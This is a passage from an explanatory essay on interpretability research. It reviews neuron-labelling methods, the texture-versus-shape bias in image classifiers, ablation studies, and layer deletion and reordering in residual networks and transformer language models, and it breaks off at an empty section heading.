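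An experiment on text suggests why a neuron's top examples look so coherent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single neuron, 82% of the sets furthest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the network placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be similar, even if the direction doesn't represent anything.

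The rotation experiment therefore supports a weak form of the single-neuron claim, that individual neurons in AlexNet are more likely to match named concepts than random mixtures of neurons are. It can't rule out that carefully chosen mixtures would do even better.

### Labels that combine concepts

Network Dissection labelled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Their program builds labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A formula of ten concepts, beginning "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", raised the score to 0.17. Concept induction, a closely related method, derives such descriptions from an ontology.

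To see why combining concepts helps, suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, 60 showing tennis courts and 30 showing baseball fields. If tennis courts cover 80 pixels in the whole dataset, the label "tennis court" scores 60/120 = 0.5. If baseball fields cover another 40, "tennis court OR baseball field" scores 90/130, or about 0.69.

Trying every formula would take far too long, so the program keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This search can drop a concept early if it is useful only in combination with others. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first practical algorithm that is certain to find the best formula. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available.

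Mu and Andreas raised the average score in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since these formulas include the single concepts. The formulas themselves are more informative than the scores. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Even the meaningful combinations sometimes contained words that don't obviously belong together. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe a detector for vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

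A formula can describe a neuron well even when the neuron isn't doing something sensible. Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (r = −0.60). In the image network, accuracy rose with fit (r = 0.31). The easily described language neurons followed crude rules. For example, one pushed the network towards "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

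### Concepts spread over several neurons

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept instead and asked how many neurons it takes to recognise it. For each concept, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every neuron $k$ in a layer. Their prediction for each pixel is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 where the neuron's activation $A_k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$, and 0 elsewhere, so the sum adds up the weights of the neurons active at each pixel. The function $\sigma$ maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half, which happens when the sum is positive. Network Dissection corresponds to giving one neuron all the weight.

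In AlexNet trained on objects, the weighted combination of neurons did at least as well as the best single neuron for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. Many of the exceptions had few training examples or very small objects, which made the weights hard to learn. Even for colours, the combination was sometimes four times as good. In the fifth layer, the best results needed about 8 neurons for outlining a part and about 16 for outlining an object. Deciding whether an image contains a concept needed about 50 for most kinds of concept.

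Individual neurons also helped to detect several concepts. One neuron in the fifth layer helped to pick out sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. The best single neuron for "dog" overlapped with the dog in some photographs but missed it entirely in many others, often because its activation never reached the threshold. An IoU computed over the whole dataset does not show these individual misses.

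The learned weights can also show which concepts a layer represents similarly. When Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights by outlining objects, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". When they learned them by classifying whole images, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw". Cats and horses share an "is a" category with dogs, whereas muzzles and paws are related to dogs by "part of". A knowledge graph read from this layer would therefore contain different relations depending on the task used to probe the same neurons.

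### Labels from CLIP

Outlining concepts by hand is slow. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues handed the job to a computer-vision model that can outline 1,825 concepts, but such a model still needs outlined examples for its own training. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without outlines by using CLIP, the network that matches images with text:

1. CLIP scores how well every probing image fits every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
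2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records the neuron's average activation on each.
3. The program picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. It rewards words that fit the strongly activating images and subtracts a penalty for words that fit images in general.

CLIP-Dissect can label five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the final layer of a scene classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its category. Using the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these neurons exactly right and Network Dissection named 44%. Oikarinen and Weng also rated CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 random neurons and judged them a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

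The program is fast, but it averages each map into one number and so ignores where in the image the neuron was active. It therefore has trouble telling a wheel detector from a tarmac detector if wheels and tarmac usually appear together. Oikarinen and Weng also report that it sometimes gives neurons labels that are too high-level. This can mislead anyone comparing layers, since an early neuron may seem to respond to a more complex concept than it does. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, discards labels that match the neuron too weakly.

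### Labels that change with the vocabulary and the dataset

All these methods choose from a list, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing with labelled concepts can find only what researchers were already looking for. A longer list helps only up to a point. When Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the exact category names for the final layer of a ResNet-50, its labels had an average similarity of 0.97 to the correct ones, where 1 is identical. The average fell to 0.53 when they used the 20,000 common words instead, and to 0.37 when they also changed the probing images.

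In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same 123 neurons of a scene classifier, each time with a different one of the collections that make up Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with one collection (score 0.069) and a horse detector with the other (0.171). The label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that these neurons do not respond to both things. The labels more likely differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

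In language models too, the concept a neuron appears to respond to can depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most excite neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four text collections, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, so someone with only one collection would have reported a single meaning.

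Researchers have begun to measure this instability. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats labelling as machine learning in reverse, searching for a label that fits a known neuron rather than a network that fits known labels. It can therefore use machine learning's statistical guarantees about when a good fit on a sample will hold more widely. It also resamples the probing dataset many times and reports a set of possible concepts for each neuron, which seems to reflect the uncertainty better than a single name. But resampling one collection of photographs cannot show how a neuron would respond to a very different collection.

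Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the network uses the concepts as intermediate steps towards its answer. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of an image network to see how easily each concept could be recognised. Broden's concepts were generally harder to recognise than the scene categories they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to recognise than "bathroom" itself. If the network recognised bathrooms by first finding the toilet, toilets should have been easier to recognise than bathrooms. The test is indirect, since a simple classifier may miss information that the network can use, but it counts against reading every "part of" link as a step in the computation.

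### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers score labels in different ways, and some scores reward bad labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets responds to the first three.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
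|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out the correct label, "pet". The first measure, called recall, does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the second, precision, does not distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 scoring measures. They took a correct concept and either removed half of its labels at random, which makes it too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

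Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a neuron responds to exactly those 10. Wrongly labelling 10 more images with the concept reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the label and the neuron still agree on the 9,980 images that have neither the label nor a response. IoU, which excludes those images, falls from 1 to 0.5.

This limits what some popular evidence can show. Raters checked the labels from Network Dissection by judging whether each one fit the images that most excite a neuron, which amounts to measuring recall. The labels behind their 71% approval rate in the fifth layer may therefore include some that are far too broad. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had people choose between two new photographs, a test that Oikarinen and colleagues class as roughly a measure called AUC. AUC also fails to penalise broad labels when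 the concept is rare.

On neurons whose correct label is known, correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones most reliably, scoring 0.88 out of 1. IoU, the measure Network Dissection uses, also did well, at 0.81. It probably scored lower because it reduces each activation to active or inactive, which discards information about how strongly the neuron responds.

No correct label is available for neurons in the middle of a network, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats each proposed label as a hypothesis and checks whether the concept activates the neuron. This should catch labels that only describe the background of the top images. But if this check were used alone, "dog" would pass as a label for the pets neuron.

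*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) returned to human judges but had them rate images from beyond the top of the activation range. It cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the images efficiently and combining the ratings statistically. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of giving it one name, clearly performed best of the five labelling methods compared.

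## Evidence from altered images and removed neurons

Scoring neurons against labels measures only correlation. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to alter the image or switch off part of the network and observe the result.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. One had a cat's outline and features but an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, classified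 the same images.

The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. With $n_s$ for the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ for the number that match the texture, it is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
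| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The figure for GoogLeNet fits poorly with the ladder. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, the network with the car detector built from windows and wheels, yet it usually classified images by texture when shape and texture conflicted.

A second result suggests that classifying ImageNet photographs hardly requires assembling parts into wholes. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields never grow beyond a fixed width, however many layers they have. With a limit of 9 pixels, in photographs about 224 pixels across, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 70.0% of the time. With a limit of 33 pixels, this rose to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets can therefore identify most dogs without processing a whole dog at once, presumably from patches of fur, eyes and noses.

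Geirhos's team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. Both networks had the same architecture, so the preference for texture came from the training photographs.

### Later networks and a misleading ratio

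Those four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and many later ones score higher. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer of that size. Size may have helped, since no network exceeded 46.4% in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), which compared smaller models. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 92% to 99% for three image generators turned into classifiers, which is as high as people score.

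Blurring may explain part of why networks that learn to produce images seem to learn about shape, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Shrinking an image blurs away its fine detail, and simply blurring the test images made the errors of almost all models more like those of people. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one design in eleven ways, from pure classification to pure modelling of images, and found the highest shape bias between those extremes.

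The ratio itself is also hard to interpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first hardly recognises anything. *FlexiViT* (2022) reports a real example in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches before processing it. Larger patches gave a higher shape bias, mainly because the network got worse at recognising textures.

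Many of the original images are hard to classify. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, only 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. People also disagreed a good deal about the textures (agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect). Kim's group therefore made new images that each show only a shape or only a texture, and scored how high the network ranked the correct label. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on these images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The even balance is probably due partly to the choice of categories, since the group picked ten with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture.

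### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion altogether. They find three faults in the test:

- The "texture" often includes colours and bits of outline, so an answer that matches it may not come from texture.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more of the image than the shape has.
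- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

There is also a problem of logic. A network might prefer texture when the two cues conflict and still do perfectly well without it. Burgert's group therefore took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges removed much of the texture, and converting the photographs to grey removed the colour. Twenty people and twelve networks took the test. This is the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

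| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more when the pieces became too small to contain a recognisable part than it did from smoothing, which should have hurt it most if it depended mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

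This supports including parts as a stage in the hierarchy, but it gives little support for the step from parts to objects. Cutting a photograph of a car into nine squares and shuffling them means the windows are no longer above the wheels, yet the basic ResNet-50 still kept 83% of its accuracy on images shuffled this way. People kept 97%, so recognizing these photographs evidently requires little assembly of parts, whether by people or networks. Most of the photographs had also been classified with high confidence by a ResNet-50, so they may have been unusually easy.

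The alterations are also imperfect, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet. Kim's group objects that the experiment does not fully account for low-level texture. I would still expect shuffling to affect a network that depended on texture alone much less than it affected this one.

The balance of cues also varies with the subject matter. Burgert's group found that the same ResNet-50 design depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. A description of what late layers use in ordinary photographs may not hold for a network trained on medical or satellite images.

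### Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the main clue is how an image's pieces are arranged. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. A network earns a point only if it recognises both. Guessing among the nine categories would earn a point about 1% of the time.

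ResNet-50 scored 17%, while EVA-CLIP, a large vision transformer trained with captions, scored 78%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not predict this ability well. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on category labels scored 24% and the one trained on captions scored 78%. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised shape bias, barely changed the score. This training seems to make a network rely less on texture without making it much better at using the arrangement of parts.

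Doshi and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the arrangement of an image's pieces starts to matter. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar activations, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, two wolves made of different pieces began to produce similar activations, and in the last layers shared pieces had no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity in every layer.

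This is some of the best evidence for the complexity claim, because the pictures hold local detail constant while the object changes. It is also evidence that the claim does not hold for every deep network, since ResNet-50 has many layers and still does not make the shift. EVA-CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in size, design and training, so the comparison does not show which of these is responsible.

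### Removing the neurons with the clearest preferences

Altered images show what a whole network depends on. To find out whether single neurons matter, researchers ablate (remove) them, usually by fixing their activation at zero for every image.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They gave each neuron a class selectivity score:

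$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that excites it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all other categories. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, more selective neurons mattered less (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summed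 this up by saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most selective neurons from a trained ResNet-50 reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

Selectivity increased with depth, as the ladder would suggest. But removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones, so the neurons that look most meaningful were in the layers where removing one did the least damage.

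Class selectivity, however, is a poor measure of whether a neuron can be named. Suppose a network sorts photographs into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and one neuron averages 2 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Its highest category average is 2, and its average over the other nine categories is 10/9, or about 1.11. Its selectivity is therefore only 0.89/3.11, or about 0.29, even though "animal" would be a perfect name for it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for categories, not features.

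### Training a network to have less selective neurons

Removing one neuron at a time can also miss a function that several neurons share. If two neurons both detect fur, removing either may do no harm because the other is still there. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes tests that remove many neurons in succession. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), single removals in that work agreed with the earlier result, but cumulative removals suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

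Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise a more basic objection. Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such neurons to begin with. They made selectivity part of the training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

Training makes the loss as small as possible. A positive $\alpha$ therefore rewards selective neurons, and a negative one penalises them.

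An ordinary ResNet-18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of test images correctly. Penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without any penalty. Pushing selectivity below about 0.10 reduced accuracy increasingly. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and $\alpha = 5$ reduced it to about 25%.

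Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them, as rotating a layer hides nameable neurons without losing information. They searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, so the penalty had not merely hidden the selectivity. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed, so the networks kept strong information about categories close to the output even when few single neurons carried it.

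So image classifiers do not need nearly as many neurons devoted to single categories as they normally develop, and may not need any. A penalty on class selectivity was not designed to test whether they need neurons for shared features, such as fur or wheels.

### Why average damage hides the harm to one category

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals in a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, but measured accuracy on each kind separately. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

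A smaller example shows how the two measures can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose a network has 100 categories and correctly classifies 60 of 100 test photographs in each. Removing a bed neuron affects only two categories. Removing a neuron with no obvious name makes the network get one fewer photograph right in every category.

| | Bedrooms correct | Youth hostels correct | Correct in each other category | Overall accuracy |
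|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0% |
| Without the bed neuron | 30 | 40 | 60 | 59.5% |
| Without the unnamed neuron | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59.0% |

Removing the bed neuron makes the network misclassify 50 more of the 10,000 photographs, and removing the unnamed one makes it misclassify 100 more. The unnamed neuron therefore matters twice as much to overall accuracy, but the bed neuron matters thirty times as much when each is judged by the category its removal hurts most.

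Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal in the real network. Removing more selective neurons tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos's group had reported, but it did more damage to the category that suffered most. How well a neuron matched a Network Dissection concept also predicted the damage to the worst-hit category, though less strongly, perhaps because a neuron for beds or trees contributes to many kinds of scene. Overall accuracy can also hide harm because some categories improve when neurons are removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such gains in VGG-19, a 19-layer network, after removing a tenth or a quarter of the filters in a layer.

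Choosing the worst of 365 categories after the fact exaggerates the damage, since some category will look bad by chance alone. But chance would not explain why the affected categories fit the neuron. When Zhou's group removed a neuron that responded to waterfalls, accuracy fell on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, with a drop of 50 points on waterfalls.

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues guards against this problem by choosing neurons on one set of photographs and measuring the damage on another. In the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would be right half the time:

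| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene reduced average accuracy on it to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The neurons that were important for the most scenes were also the ones that best matched a named concept. This indicates that nameable neurons contribute to the network's classifications, at least in that layer. The evidence supports links between a scene and what it contains, such as ski resorts and snow, rather than "is a" links between a category and a broader one.

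### What a name implies about use

Removing a neuron may ruin the network's recognition of some category even though no word or short phrase describes what activates that neuron, while a neuron with a clear name may have no effect on any answer.

Even if removing a neuron harms a network's performance, the neuron's name may still be wrong. If removing the "bed" neuron makes the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, the network was using that neuron, but it may have been using it to detect pillows or folded cloth. Altering the images could help separate these possibilities. If the neuron stops responding when someone digitally removes the pillows and leaves the bed, "bed" was the wrong name.

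A small effect from removing a neuron is even harder to interpret, because the neuron may have a duplicate or may matter only for a category that the test photographs barely include. A neuron's measured importance also depends partly on the value that the experimenter substitutes for its activation. Morcos's group found that fixing neurons at their average activation did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero.

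## Evidence from transformers, where every layer adds to a running total

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional, but the language models behind chatbots and many recent image networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Researchers who talk about a language model's neurons usually mean the units of its MLPs.

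A transformer layer adds its output to what the earlier layers have produced, whereas a layer in AlexNet passes on only its own output. A result from a transformer's first layer can therefore reach the last one unchanged, which makes it harder to say that any one layer represents a level of description.

### The residual stream

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update that each layer performs:

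$$x_l = x_{l-1} + f_l(x_{l-1})$$

Here $x_{l-1}$ is a token's list of numbers before layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer computes from it. The route that carries $x_{l-1}$ past $f_l$ unchanged is a skip connection, and the running total is the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the total is the starting value plus every layer's contribution:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l(x_{l-1})$$

Suppose the list has three numbers and starts as (4, 0, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 2, 0) and layer 2 adds (0, 0, 5), so layer 3 receives (4, 2, 5). The 4 comes straight from the input, the 2 from layer 1 and the 5 from layer 2. If someone removes layer 2, layer 3 receives (4, 2, 0), which lacks layer 2's result but still has the usual form. In AlexNet, layer 3 receives only the output of layer 2.

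The MLP's contribution is also a sum. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed list of numbers, its output vector. The activation determines how much the neuron adds to the stream, and the output vector determines what it adds. A neuron therefore has two possible descriptions, one of the inputs that activate it and one of its effect on the stream. Labelling methods such as Network Dissection give only the first.

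"What layer 20 represents" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean what the neurons in layer 20 respond to, or what the stream contains after layer 20, most of which may have been added much earlier. Neurons in the same layer can also depend on different amounts of processing. One neuron in layer 20 might rely mainly on the original token, and another on a result that took fifteen layers to compute.

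### Deleting layers from image networks

Residual networks (ResNets) had skip connections before transformers did. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) used them to test how much each layer depends on the one before. Zeiler and Fergus had retrained AlexNet after leaving layers out, but Veit and colleagues removed layers from trained networks without retraining, which is a harsher test.

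"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compared a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both networks sorted small photographs into ten categories. Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. The ResNet consists of 54 blocks, each with its own skip connection, and for most blocks, deleting that block alone made no noticeable difference. With ten blocks deleted, the ResNet misclassified about 20% of photographs, compared with 90% for guessing.

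To explain this, Veit and colleagues wrote out the calculation for a network with several blocks. For two blocks it is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

With two blocks, information can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each extra block doubles the number, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. More than 95% of the paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. Most of the training signal came through even shorter paths, 10 to 34 layers long in a 110-layer network. The paths are not fully separate, because $f_2$ processes the sum of $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$ rather than each term on its own, but the number of paths left intact explains why a missing block does so little harm.

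Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks. The error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. If each block had needed the output of the one before it, the network should have failed at once.

This is strong evidence against a hierarchy with 54 levels, but not against one with a few broad stages. The swaps involved only blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same size, which excluded the blocks that reduce the resolution of the feature maps. Those blocks separate one stage of a ResNet from the next, and deleting them did the most damage.

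### Reordering the layers of a language model

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried similar changes on language models, mainly Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes or none.

Skipping one of the first layers of Llama2-7B was catastrophic for its ability to predict the missing word in a passage. Skipping a middle layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, did far less damage. Sun and colleagues then changed whole blocks of middle layers and compared the results on several tests, including science questions, common-sense questions and mathematical word problems. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

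| Change to the middle layers | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Quickly falls to guessing |
| Skip them all | Declines gradually |
| Run them side by side and average the results | Declines gradually, except on mathematics, where it fails sooner |
| Run them in reverse order | Slightly better than side by side |
| Run them in random order | Better than reverse order |
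| Run them side by side, three times over | Among the least harmful |

The first row shows that the middle layers do different jobs, since replacing them with copies of one layer worked worse than skipping them. The reversed and shuffled versions show that these jobs do not form a strict sequence. If each middle layer could use only the finished output of the layer before it, reversing the layers should have worked worse than skipping them, but it worked better.

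The last row is evidence that the layers depend on each other to some extent. Layers running side by side cannot use each other's results. Feeding their averaged output back through them lets each layer use what the others added, and this helped. In the painter comparison, a painter who specialises in wheels may need to see the body of a car first. The best number of repeats was roughly proportional to the number of layers running side by side.

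How much the order of the layers matters depends on the task. Mathematical and abstract reasoning suffered most from nearly every change, while tests of common sense suffered less. Sun and colleagues suggest that solving a problem in steps needs the layers in order, whereas a task that depends mostly on word meanings does not.

They also measured how similar the residual stream is after different layers. In Llama2-13B, which has 40 layers, the stream fell into four or five groups: after the first layer, after the next three, after the middle layers, and after the last one or two. A model with 40 layers therefore seems to have a beginning, a middle and an end, with most of the layers in the middle.

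Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reached a similar result by deleting single layers or swapping neighbours in several families of language models. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Lad's group proposes four stages of processing. The first joins pieces of words into larger units, the second builds up features of the text, the third turns these into candidate next words, and the last narrows down the candidates. Each stage covers many layers, and the boundaries between stages are gradual. The last two stages bring the stream back to particular words instead of making it more abstract.

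### Early and late layers in vision transformers

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the layers of vision transformers and ResNets using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the extent to which images that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in another. Early and late layers differed clearly in the ResNets, while the vision transformers showed much more even similarity from the first layer to the last.

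Raghu's group found two reasons why earlier and later layers in vision transformers resemble each other. Some attention in the earliest layers covers the whole image, so these layers are not limited to small windows. The skip connections also carry early information forward much more strongly than in ResNets. When the researchers trained a vision transformer with the skip connection missing from one layer, the layers before that point no longer resembled the layers after it.

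But later layers can contribute a lot even when similarity is high. Suppose the running total is (10, 0) and a later layer adds (0, 1). The old and new totals have a similarity of about 0.995, where 1 means the same direction, yet the second number might determine the network's answer. The same caveat applies to the comparison of Llama2's layers.

*From Colors to Classes*, a later study that labels neurons in vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, reports mostly colours and textures in early layers and more specific things, such as objects and animals, in deeper ones. The shift Doshi and colleagues found in EVA-CLIP, from an image's pieces to the animal they form, is similar. So complexity can rise with depth in a vision transformer even though its layers resemble each other overall, because new features add to the old ones without replacing them.

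### From grammar to meaning

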